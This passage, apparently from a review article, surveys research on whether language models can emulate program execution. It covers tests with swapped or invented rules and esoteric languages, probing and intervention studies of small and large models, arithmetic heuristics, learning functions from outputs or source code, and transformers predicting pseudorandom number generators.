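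A model can't ignore the new symbols in the same way, because they mean nothing without the rules. DeepSeek-Qwen's 98% is good evidence that it used the definitions in the prompt. Ministral scored 91% with written steps and 32% without them, so the steps can matter a lot.

Longer programs lowered all of these scores. On the generated programs, DeepSeek-Qwen fell to 89% with the standard rules, 58% with swapped symbols and 68% with new ones. Missed divisions alone can't explain such a large drop with swapped symbols. Many of the errors on these programs were predictions that a broken program would run.

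### Obscure and invented languages

Another way to take away familiar patterns is to use a real language that hardly anyone writes. Brainfuck, designed to be difficult, has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents:

```
+++++[>++++<-]
```

This program multiplies 5 by 4. It sets the first cell to 5, then repeatedly moves right, adds 4, moves back and subtracts 1 until the first cell is 0. The second cell ends at 20.

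*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 standard programming problems in Brainfuck and four other obscure languages. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, but only about 2,000 labelled as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. The prompt included the documentation for each language. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages, even with feedback from failed attempts. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, a language made only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.

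A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems as agents that could edit files and run their programs any number of times. GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the Brainfuck problems this way, up from 2.5% with the documentation alone. Across four languages, it averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

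Instead of writing Brainfuck by hand, the agents often wrote Python programs that generated it, with named variables in place of cell positions. On one problem, Opus wrote a 1,884-character program by hand that failed, then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64.

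The low scores in the first experiment therefore didn't show that the models were unable to work with Brainfuck's rules. GPT-5.4 had solved at most 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems with up to five rounds of feedback from running its programs. As an agent with unlimited runs, it solved 36%, even when it had to write the Brainfuck itself. But neither experiment tests emulation directly, because the models had to write programs rather than predict their outputs, and the successful agents could use a real interpreter to see what their code did.

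Few tests ask models to predict the output of programs written in invented languages. CaaLM, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict what programs print, scored 96.2% on 52 tests, according to its developer. Only 19 of those tests used invented languages, which is too few to support a strong conclusion, and the developer describes those languages as not very different from ordinary code.

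### What a slip proves

People also make mistakes when rules change. A programmer who moves from Python to R, which counts from 1, will keep using 0 for the first position for a while, but this doesn't mean the programmer never understood lists. Wu and colleagues accept that people short of time might do worse under unfamiliar rules, but expect, without having tested it, that people could answer correctly given enough time to check their work. The comparison also depends on how much time a model gets, since models that write long reasoning have something like the time to check, and they make fewer of these mistakes.

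Reasoning doesn't reliably stop models from falling back on the familiar rules, though. When Qwen2.5 32B wrote out its steps, its score on the short C\* programs rose from 29% to 77% under the standard rules, but only from 4% to 8% with swapped symbols. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) edited well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. They found that reasoning models often overrode the stated conditions and solved the familiar version. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports similar errors in three leading models after a prompt redefined an operator or a logic gate.

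A deeper problem with using these tests to decide whether a model has inferred Python's rules is that the real Python interpreter would fail most of them. If someone adds a comment that lists now start at position 1, Python will still count from 0, because its rules are fixed. A network could likewise have learned a general procedure for ordinary Python that it can't adjust on request. A model might fail the ThonPy test for that reason, or because it memorized cases or learned shortcuts. The test measures whether the model can replace a rule with one from its prompt, which is an ability beyond inferring the original rules.

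Swapping `len` and `print` is different because Python allows it. An interpreter handles the swap correctly, so a model that doesn't has failed to emulate Python, at least in that case. More tests of this kind would be useful. For example, Python lets programmers redefine `+` for their own types of object, so a tester could make it subtract.

Success is easier to interpret, but what it shows depends on how the model answered. Gemini's 97% with swapped symbols is strong evidence that the model can apply rules it has just read, since recalling the usual outputs would have given wrong answers. But Gemini reasons before it answers, and may have first restated each rule or translated the whole program into ordinary C. It would then still have followed the rules, but partly in text, so the score would not show that the network can apply them internally when it has to give the output in a single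 pass.

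## What is found inside models that predict programs

When a model answers without writing out its steps, researchers examine its internal activity, meaning the numbers its layers compute, to find out how it produced the answer. Some train small models from scratch on artificial programs, so that they know exactly what the training text contained. Others study large models trained on web text, which are harder to analyze but are the kind people actually use to emulate Python.

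### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a quantity from a model's activity. For example, a researcher could run the model on thousands of sessions like the one that sets x to 4 and then multiplies it by 3, each with different numbers, and train a probe to predict x from the activity at the end of the second line. If the probe predicts x correctly in new sessions, the activity contains enough information to determine x.

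This doesn't show that the model has worked out x, because the activity also contains information about the text, including the 4 and the 3, and a powerful probe could learn to multiply them itself. In the extreme case, if a model only copied the source code, a Python interpreter used as a probe could compute x from the copy. Many researchers therefore use linear probes, which can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. But a linear probe may miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form. And even if the model has computed x, its later layers may never use it.

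Researchers test whether the model uses the information by intervening, which means changing the model's activity while it runs and checking whether the output changes. Patching copies in activity from a run on a slightly different program. Steering pushes the activity in a direction that seems to represent some concept. Ablation removes part of the activity or replaces it with an average.

Suppose the session goes on to print x + 1. If copying some activity from a session that starts with x = 5 changes the output from 13 to 16, that activity affects the output. But activity from one of the last layers may already contain the finished answer, 16, so copying it would reveal little about how the model computed it. Steering and ablation can push the network into a state that no real text would produce, so researchers check for this by making similar changes at random and comparing the effects.

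### A small model trained on robot programs

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Their version has no loops or conditions, and the robot can only move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker.

The training data came from 500,000 random robot programs of 6 to 10 instructions, each run on five random grids. Each training example gave the five starting grids and the five final grids, followed by the program. A model with 350 million parameters learned from scratch to predict this text. It mainly had to write a program that turned the given starting grids into the given final grids, which is the reverse of emulation. The text never showed where the robot was partway through a program.

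For the first half of training, only about 10% of the programs the model wrote for new grids were correct, and it often repeated the same few programs. In the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but only 25% were correct. The share passed 90% in the last quarter and was 92.4% by the end of training.

At regular points in training, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activity as it wrote each instruction. They trained probes to predict from this activity which way the robot was facing, where it was relative to its starting square, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Probe accuracy was lowest while the model was learning to write varied programs, then rose steadily, closely tracking the share of correct programs. At the end of training, average accuracy over the three facts was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a two-layer network probe.

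The two-layer probe is also the one most able to run the robot's program itself, so it could have worked out the states from activity that contained only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the model's recorded activity but changed what the instructions meant. One version swapped left and right, and the other reassigned all five instructions (`turnRight` moved the robot forward and `putMarker` turned it left, for example). They ran the programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting states from the original activity. If the activity held only the grids and instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings about as well as the old ones.

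| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every score fell, and Jin and Rinard concluded that the model's activity represents the robot's real state. But the two-layer probe still reached 76.1% for a robot that followed rules the model had never encountered, which shows how much a probe can work out on its own.

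Some of the fall in the last column probably has a simpler cause. Two of the five instructions turn the robot under the original meanings, but four do under the reassigned ones, so any probe has to account for more turns. Swapping left and right avoids this problem because it mirrors the robot's path, unless an obstacle interferes. The prompt also contains the final grids, which match the robot's final position only under the original meanings. A probe could use them to predict the robot's position near the end of a program, which would raise the original scores but not the others.

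Jin and Rinard offer only thin evidence for their further suggestion that the model represents states its program has not yet reached. The two-layer probe predicted the robot's state two instructions ahead with 77.3% accuracy, while assuming that the robot would stay in its true current state was 75.6% accurate. One instruction ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe.

Jin and Rinard never altered the model's internal activity, so their experiment doesn't show that the model uses the robot's state to choose the next instruction. The experiment is still relevant to Bender and Koller's argument about learning meaning from form. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers equipped it to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model was trained only to predict the next token.

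### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did intervene on a small model's activity. Their programs look like this, but with 16 assignments:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. The model has to follow the chain from z to q to b to 8 and ignore the other chain. In training, the chains that led to the answer had up to four assignments. The researchers trained a transformer with 38 million parameters and 12 layers on 450,000 such programs, and it got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

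The model learned in three stages. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, because it had learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut worked well because long chains in the generated programs tended to start near the top. Much later, accuracy jumped again, to 99%. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same stages.

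To find out what the model had learned, the researchers made a second version of each program with a different number at the start of the chain, such as `b = 5`. They then copied the activity at one position and layer from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original. If the model then answered 5, that activity carried the value.

The value moved along the chain from line to line. Each layer has several attention heads, which can copy information from different positions. One head in layer 6 handled most of the first step. Heads in layers 7 to 9 handled the next two, and heads in layer 11 moved the value to the position where the model answers. One head in layer 8 took part in two steps, which is evidence that the model reuses an operation instead of learning each step separately.

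The model also kept its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the number often moved straight to the final position after one layer instead of passing along the chain. This did no harm in ordinary test programs. But when the researchers varied program length, accuracy on first-line answers fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, while accuracy on answers from later lines stayed high from 2 to 25 lines. So one network can contain both a general rule and a shortcut, and a test score above 99.9% doesn't show which one produced a given answer.

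The model remained accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer was not on the first two lines. It has only 12 layers, so it can't have moved the value one step per layer. It may combine several steps at once, which would also help explain why the researchers lost track of the value partway along four-step chains. The test may be easier than it looks, though, because if these programs had the usual 16 assignments, at most three lines lay outside the chain, leaving few other numbers to choose from.

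An interpreter stores the current value of every variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière looked for such a record in the model by training linear probes to read all the variables at the end of each line. Even in the best layer, the probes found the right value for only 31% of the variables that had a value, and the complete state in only 9% of cases. The patching results suggest that the probes did poorly because the model fetches a value from the line that holds it instead of gathering the values in one place. A failed probe for program state therefore doesn't show that a model can't follow the program.

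### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Other small models predict well without learning the rule that generated their data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) introduces a test for whether a model has learned a suspected rule. The researchers train the model on a small artificial dataset that obeys the rule and record how it extends the data to new cases. Repeating this with many datasets shows whether the model tends to generalise according to the rule. The test needs no access to the model's internal activity.

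MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" with each move, and a model learns to predict the calls. From the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to the second pad. A model that had inferred the row of pads should apply anything new it learns about one sequence to the other. Models tended to do so on rows of two or three pads but not on longer ones.

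In a long row, a model can still predict the calls well from a rough idea of the frog's position, because the frog is rarely at either end and the same three calls are possible everywhere else. Inferring the exact position would lower the log loss only slightly. Similarly, if programs only ever printed whether a total was positive, a model could predict most outputs from a rough estimate of the total.

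In their main experiment, Vafa et al. trained models to predict the paths of planets. Newton's laws explain these paths by a force that depends on mass and distance, but a model that has seen part of an orbit can continue it without using the force. Kepler similarly described the shape and timing of orbits decades before Newton explained them. On new physics tasks, the models consistently failed to apply Newton's mechanics and behaved as if they had learned separate heuristics for each task.

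This may reflect the training set-up as much as transformers in general. According to *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply to that study, dividing space into tokens can hide that two points are close together. Its remedies include having the model predict coordinates as continuous numbers and making those predictions robust to noise. It concludes that choices like these are key to whether a transformer learns the true laws. Similarly, in Siems and colleagues' experiments with partly hidden program states, a recurrent network learned a rule that a transformer missed in the same data.

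### Features for errors and addition in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known interventions on how a large model handles code are in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot model released in March 2024. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity in the middle of the model. It approximates that activity as a sum of features from a list of up to 34 million, with fewer than 300 active on average at any token. The researchers interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it, rather than specifying its meaning in advance.

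One feature was active on a misspelled variable in a Python session, `rihgt` instead of `right`. It also responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Another feature responded to functions that add. It was active on the name `bar` when `bar` returned x + y but not when it returned x * y. It was also active when `bar` called another function that added, so it depended on more than a nearby plus sign.

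The researchers tested whether these features affect the output by holding each one at a fixed value while the model ran. The table shows the results.

| Code in the prompt | Change | Output without the change | Output with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct `add` function, called with 1 and 2 | Error feature held at 3 times its maximum | 3 | An error message |
| The same function with `rihgt`, called with 1 and 2 | Error feature held at −5 times its maximum | An error message | 3 |
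| A function that multiplies, called with 1 and 2 | Addition feature held at 5 times its maximum | 2 | 3 |

(The first two prompts were Python sessions. The third asked the chatbot what some code would output.)

In the first case, the error message said that Python can't add one whole number to another, which no real interpreter would print. The feature made the model produce an error, and the model made up a plausible-sounding reason for it. In the second case, the model printed what the code would have produced without the typo. When the researchers added a new `>>>` to the end of the same prompt, the model rewrote the function with the typo corrected, though they warn that this result depended on the details of the prompt.

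The third case is the most informative about emulation. The model correctly added the two arguments and explained that the function returned their sum, so the change seems to have replaced the operation but not the arguments. We would expect this if the model represents the operation separately from its arguments.

These are individual examples, so we can't tell from them how often the same changes would work on other programs. The experiments also used extreme values, including negative five times a feature's maximum, when in normal use a feature is never negative. They are therefore good evidence that the features can control the output, but weaker evidence of how the model normally decides what to print. Because Anthropic had not published the training data, we also can't tell whether the model learned these features from web text alone.

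### When a readable answer is not yet usable

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared what a probe can read from a model's activity with what the model itself can use. They gave 16 open models short Python programs that output a single digit. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the answer from the activity at the end of the prompt. They also copied that activity into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, then ran the model's remaining layers. If the model still gave the right digit, the activity contained the answer in a form those layers could use.

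In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the model the researchers studied most closely, the probe was first right an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the network, before the first layer where both methods were right. Some of this gap may be due to luck, because a probe guessing among ten digits will often be right at some early layer. But the main results held when they required correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

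The two methods also distinguish different kinds of failure. When the programs called functions inside functions, the probe could still read the answer about as early, but the model less often converted it into a usable form. As the depth of the calls rose from one to three, the share of programs on which the model reached a usable answer and kept it fell from 61.1% to 2.5%. With longer arithmetic, the model often reached a usable answer but lost it in later layers. Putting the earlier activity back at a later layer restored the right answer in 47.8% of such failures, averaged across tasks.

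Chen and colleagues also compared loops with the same updates written out one after another. An interpreter performs the same calculations either way, but the model more often got the answer into usable form when the program was a loop. When each update changed two linked variables, the researchers traced much of this difference to the small networks in two late layers. Copying those networks' output from the loop run into the written-out run corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying output from a random run corrected none. The copied output may have contained the finished answer, so the experiment is better evidence of where the two runs differ than of how the model calculates the answer in either.

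Information that probes can read from a model is sometimes hard to control as well. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied the roles variables play in ordinary code, such as keeping a running total or holding the largest value so far. They trained probes on five pretrained models to distinguish variables with a given role from similar ones without it. The probes did well, and giving the variables neutral names barely lowered their scores, so they weren't relying mainly on names like `total`.

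The researchers then edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the edited version lower than the original in 81 to 88% of pairs, but they still classified 68 to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. The probes had detected something related to the role that often remained after the role was gone.

Steering worked even less well. Vasson and colleagues removed features associated with a role while three of the models wrote code. In the largest model, this removed the role in 131 of 187 cases, but the program passed its tests in only 15 of them. When only passing programs were counted as successes, removing the chosen features did not work clearly better than removing random ones. So a few striking successes, like those from Claude 3 Sonnet, can occur even when the overall success rate is low. The comparison with Claude 3 Sonnet is loose because Vasson and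 colleagues used different models, which had to write programs instead of predicting their output.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Most programs do some arithmetic, so any model that emulates them needs a way to add and multiply. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for that method in several large language models. They found that many neurons, the individual units in each layer's small network, respond to simple patterns in the numbers. For example, some are active when an input lies in a certain range, and one neuron in layer 30 favours results between 4 and 6.

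When a network adds 47 and 86, one neuron might make results from 120 to 139 more likely, another results that end in 3, and a third multiples of 7. Only 133 fits all three. With enough neurons like these, a network can get nearly every sum right in the range it has learned, without carrying digits from one column to the next. This is the collection of shortcuts described earlier, but large enough to cover most cases.

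Nikankin and colleagues found that a combination of such heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy, and concluded that the models used neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. The heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training. Throughout training, removing a few heuristics relevant to a particular sum sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers regard this as evidence against the idea that a separate, general algorithm takes over later.

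Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposed that the models add by combining rotations, as on a clock. On a dial with ten positions, for example, moving 5 places forward from 7 gives 2, the last digit of 12. The two accounts may describe some of the same machinery, because many of the heuristic neurons respond to a number's approximate size or its remainder, which the helix represents as height and angle.

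*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al.) found that models learning multiplication pick up the easiest patterns first. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their size, but a middle digit can depend on almost all the digits of both numbers, so models are worst at the middle digits. Zaremba and Sutskever's network made the same kind of mistake.

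These heuristics also apply to arithmetic that isn't written as plain sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three of Meta's Llama models the same calculations in symbols, in Python code and as word problems. The table shows how many of 2,520 multiplications each model got right.

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
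| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The models' scores differed across the three formats, while a calculator's would not. Even so, many of the most important neurons in the later layers were the same for all three. Removing these shared neurons quickly ruined the models' arithmetic, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

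The researchers then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They concluded that the model uses the same machinery for both formats, and that it fails when this machinery is in a different state. But about four fifths of the labels they gave to the shared addition neurons in Llama 3 8B describe the result, such as its range or its digits. Copying those neurons' activity largely copies the answer into the failed run, so the test would probably have succeeded even if the model had computed the answer differently in each format.

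A model could follow a program step by step and still use heuristics for the arithmetic within each step. In Wu, Geiger and Millière's programs, the network only had to pass a number along unchanged. If the line were `q = b + 47`, it would have to find b in the same way and then add 47. A wrong sum would not mean that it had failed to follow the program, since the error could be in the addition. A network that is excellent at arithmetic could also fetch the wrong variable. A model can therefore have learned a rule for one part of a line of code and a set of shortcuts for another.

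## Learning a function from its outputs or from its source code

Researchers can also test what a model infers from text by controlling the text it trains on. They invent a function, train the model on only its outputs or only its source code, and then ask for something the text never contained. The model may predict outputs for inputs like those in training, predict them for inputs outside that range, or state the rule in words or code. A model that can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

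### Naming a hidden function

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on short Python files like this one:

```
from functions import kwoats, adarnq
out = kwoats(-75)
print(out)
```

The correct reply was −19, because `kwoats` divides by 4 and rounds down. The model was instructed to act as a Python interpreter, but no file showed what `kwoats` does, so the model had to learn that from the function's outputs.

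There were 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name. About half of the 96,000 training files gave one function's output for one whole number from −99 to 98. Each function's output for each input therefore appeared about 13 times in these files, so the model could have learned to predict these outputs by memorizing them. The other files combined the outputs of eight of the functions or added numbers to them.

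After training, the researchers asked the model questions such as "What function does gtipfi compute?" The prompt contained no examples, and the model had to reply with only code, which the researchers ran to check. As a baseline, they asked about the other names and counted how often the model gave the tested function's definition. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would score about 5%.

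GPT-3.5 beat the baseline and could define most of the simpler functions. It could also work out a function's input from its output, although the training files always gave the input first. In one question, `qwyxbb(n)` was −76 and the model had to find n, which was −75.

The model struggled with functions that both multiply and add, such as 3n + 2. It defined n − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define n + 5. It often answered n + 1, n + 2 or n + 3 instead, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a small number. Models trained on larger constants could define even n + 883, so rarity doesn't explain the failure. Treutlein and colleagues don't know the cause and warn that results for individual functions are noisy.

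The model was much weaker at combining functions. When it had seen the functions only on their own, it beat the baseline by 6 points at applying one function to the output of another, and by 20 points at adding or subtracting two outputs. A real interpreter with both definitions would get all of these right. But the model had to answer immediately, so it may have learned both definitions and been unable to apply them both in one pass.

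Another task showed that a model can state what it has learned but apply it less well outside the training range. The researchers replaced the name of a city, such as Paris, with a code and trained GPT-3.5 on the city's distances to others at least 2,000 km away. The model named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. Its estimates of the distances to new faraway cities were off by 283 km on average. It did worse on nearby cities, even when it could name the hidden city, probably because it had trouble giving distances shorter than any in training.

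In a third task, the generator was random. A model trained on flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time minimises its log loss by predicting heads with 80% probability, but the trained models all gave heads more than 90%. The researchers suggest that this could be a side effect of the models' earlier training as chatbots or of OpenAI's unpublished training method.

### What the training changed

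In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the function experiment with Gemma 3 12B, an open model whose internals they could inspect. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained small add-on networks called adapters. The model almost never identified the function when every layer had an adapter, but with a single adapter in an early layer it did well on 3n + 2, one of the functions that GPT-3.5 had struggled to define. The researchers think the larger set of adapters overfitted the training examples. So a model's ability to state a rule can depend on how it was trained as well as on what the text contained.

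The single adapter nearly always added the same direction to the model's activity, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training one fixed direction from scratch, and adding it only where the function's name appeared, also let the model identify the function.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represented the function, and that training only linked the new name to it. If so, the model would resemble the ideal predictor, which shifts weight among generators already on its list. In this experiment, it would have recognized a familiar function rather than built a new one.

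The evidence for this is incomplete. Repeating the training from different random starting points produced considerably different directions. These directions also differed from the one that turns the activity for the made-up name into the activity for an ordinary name such as `divide_by_four`. If the model stored each function in one place, we might expect closer agreement.

### Good predictions from a badly stated rule

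A model can also infer a rule from examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four open models 100 or 200 labelled examples of rules such as "yes if the third attribute is high and the fifth is low or medium". They made sure only one rule of the permitted kind fitted the examples.

The models often predicted the labels of new examples accurately but stated the wrong rule. Their stated rules tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many levels. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. Training the models to state such rules helped, and the improvement carried over to rules that combined their conditions differently.

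Some of this gap comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues measured predictions on 32 new examples at a time, but a stated rule had to give the right label for every possible example, or for up to 4,096 of them when there were too many to check. A slightly wrong rule could therefore produce accurate predictions and still be marked wrong. The results show that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model has inferred the exact rule, but they don't show that the models were predicting without any rule.

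### Learning from code that never runs

Most code in training data appears without its output. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether a model can learn to run a function after training on only its source code. They generated functions with made-up names, such as:

```
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

The researchers trained models in two stages. The first stage contained the source code of 100 functions and 30 worked examples of each. The second contained only the source code of 100 other functions. They then asked the models for the outputs of the second 100 functions, without showing the code again.

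Before training, the models got none of these right, since they had never seen the functions. Either stage alone gave little or no improvement. After both stages, Qwen3-14B was right 37% of the time. The first stage seems to teach the model how to use code it has read.

The models did better when they wrote a chain of thought, perhaps partly because they could write out the code from memory and then work through it much as if it had been in the prompt. To answer directly, a model has to retrieve the function and run it in one pass. The models could sometimes do this, and larger ones did it better. When questions required applying one learned function to the output of another, GPT-4o answered some correctly without a chain of thought, but the smaller models failed.

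Source code worked better than an equivalent description in English, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest this is because English is more ambiguous or because models have had more practice reasoning from code. Presenting the same code after many differently worded requests was also essential. Even then, the models were less reliable than when the code was in the prompt.

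After the first stage, one function's source code could teach the model about as much as 100 examples of that function being run. Source code also helped with unusual inputs. The researchers trained GPT-4o on invented ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When the examples favored certain shifts, the model did worse on others. Training on the cipher's source code made its accuracy more even across shifts, and training on both the code and the examples worked best.

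Even the model trained on source code did better with very small and very large shifts, which move each letter only a short way around the alphabet, whereas an interpreter would handle every shift equally well. The model had learned something more general than the examples, but it could apply what it had learned better to some inputs than to others.

Web text isn't divided into two stages. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on all the data mixed together. As they repeated the source code more often, in varied wording, the results approached those of two-stage training. So during ordinary training, a model could plausibly learn what a piece of code does if the code is repeated often. But all these models already knew Python. The experiments show that they can learn a new function built from familiar operations, but don't show how they learned what `+` and `abs` do.

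What a model learns from source code in one programming language can also carry over to others. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports this for models trained on invented algorithms written only in Python.

### Tracing answers back to the training text

Another approach is to start from a model's answer and ask which training documents contributed to it. The most direct test would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the results, but this is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with influence functions. For each document, they calculated approximately:

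```
influence = sum over all parameters of
    (change in the parameter if the document counted slightly more)
  × (effect of that parameter on the answer's log probability)
```

A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. The first factor is hard to calculate because changing one parameter affects the best values of the others. The researchers approximated these interactions and included only part of each layer, treating the attention patterns as fixed.

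The study used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents from the models' training data. The models answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved short arithmetic, the slope of a line, or simple equations. They wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger one's. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this difference, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

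Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that gave the method in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function containing this line:

```
const m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1);
```

The line gives the formula without applying it to any numbers. This fits Cook and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from source code to do what the code describes. The evidence comes from ordinary training text, so it is more relevant to how emulation arises, but less direct.

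The scores measure the probability of the whole written solution, so a document could score well by helping the model learn the solution's layout. Ruis and colleagues found that layout explained some of the similarity between questions, although they attribute most of it to the method. They also scored only a sample of the training data, which may have left out more influential documents that contained the answers, but they think this is unlikely because the top documents were so relevant. They ignored the models' later training as assistants and chose only kinds of question that the models could already answer reliably. The study supports the idea that models learn from descriptions of a method, but it did not test whether they could give the output of a program.

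### Learning a pseudorandom generator

Pseudorandom number generators are a harder test because their output looks random. The model must predict the next number from the previous ones, without being given the rule or the seed.

The simplest kind is the linear congruential generator. It multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and takes the remainder after dividing by m:

```
next = (a × x + c) mod m
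```

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, the generator produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2 and so on. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained small transformers on such sequences and tested them on values of a and c that weren't in the training data, so the models couldn't succeed by recalling sequences. A one-layer model learned the task for m = 2,048, and a two-layer model learned it for m = 2^32, or about 4 billion.

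The models predicted from repeating patterns in the sequence instead of working out a and c and applying the formula. In the sequence above, odd and even numbers alternate. The remainders after division by 4 repeat every four numbers (1, 0, 3, 2), and the remainders after division by 8 repeat every eight. In binary, the last digit repeats every two numbers, the last two digits every four, and so on. To predict the number after 14, a model can look back eight places, find 1, and infer that the answer is 1 or 9. It must be 9, because this generator doesn't repeat a number until it has produced all 16.

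Tao and colleagues found that their one-layer model used this pattern. It attended most strongly to the number that came 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two places earlier, whichever was the farthest back the sequence allowed, and copied that number's final binary digits. Its accuracy jumped each time the sequence became long enough for the next power of two. When the researchers blocked attention to all other positions, the model could still copy the final digits but couldn't predict the earlier ones, which it normally worked out by combining numbers from several other distances.

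The length of sequence the models needed also suggests that they weren't solving for a and c. In the test sequences where m is a power of two, neighbouring numbers always differ by an odd number, so three numbers are enough to solve for a and c exactly if m is known. The models needed more than three, and the count grew roughly as the fourth root of m. They had learned a consequence of the generator's rule that holds for every a and c, but they didn't run the generator.

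When m also varied, models needed at least three layers and could handle new values of m up to about 65,000. One part of the network estimated m from the largest number so far in the sequence. When the researchers replaced that part's output with its output from a sequence with a smaller m, the model's predictions often fell below the smaller m.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) then studied permuted congruential generators, the family that includes the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. These generators update a hidden number with the formula above, scramble its binary digits and output only some of them.

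| Generator | What the model had to infer | Largest m learned | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same m throughout | a and c | 2^32 | Grows roughly as the fourth root of m |
| Linear, new m | a, c and m | 2^16 | Grows roughly as the fourth to cube root of m |
| Permuted, same m throughout | a, c and the hidden number | 2^22 | About half the square root of m |

(The last column uses different standards of accuracy: 100%, 60% and 90%.)

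The amount of data needed rose quickly with m. For m = 2^22, the training data contained more than 5 billion tokens, and the model needed about 1,000 numbers from a new sequence before it could predict reliably. From m = 2^20 upwards, models made almost no progress within the researchers' training budget unless they first learned a smaller generator. If the trend continued to m = 2^128, the value NumPy's generator uses, a model would need about 9 quintillion numbers.

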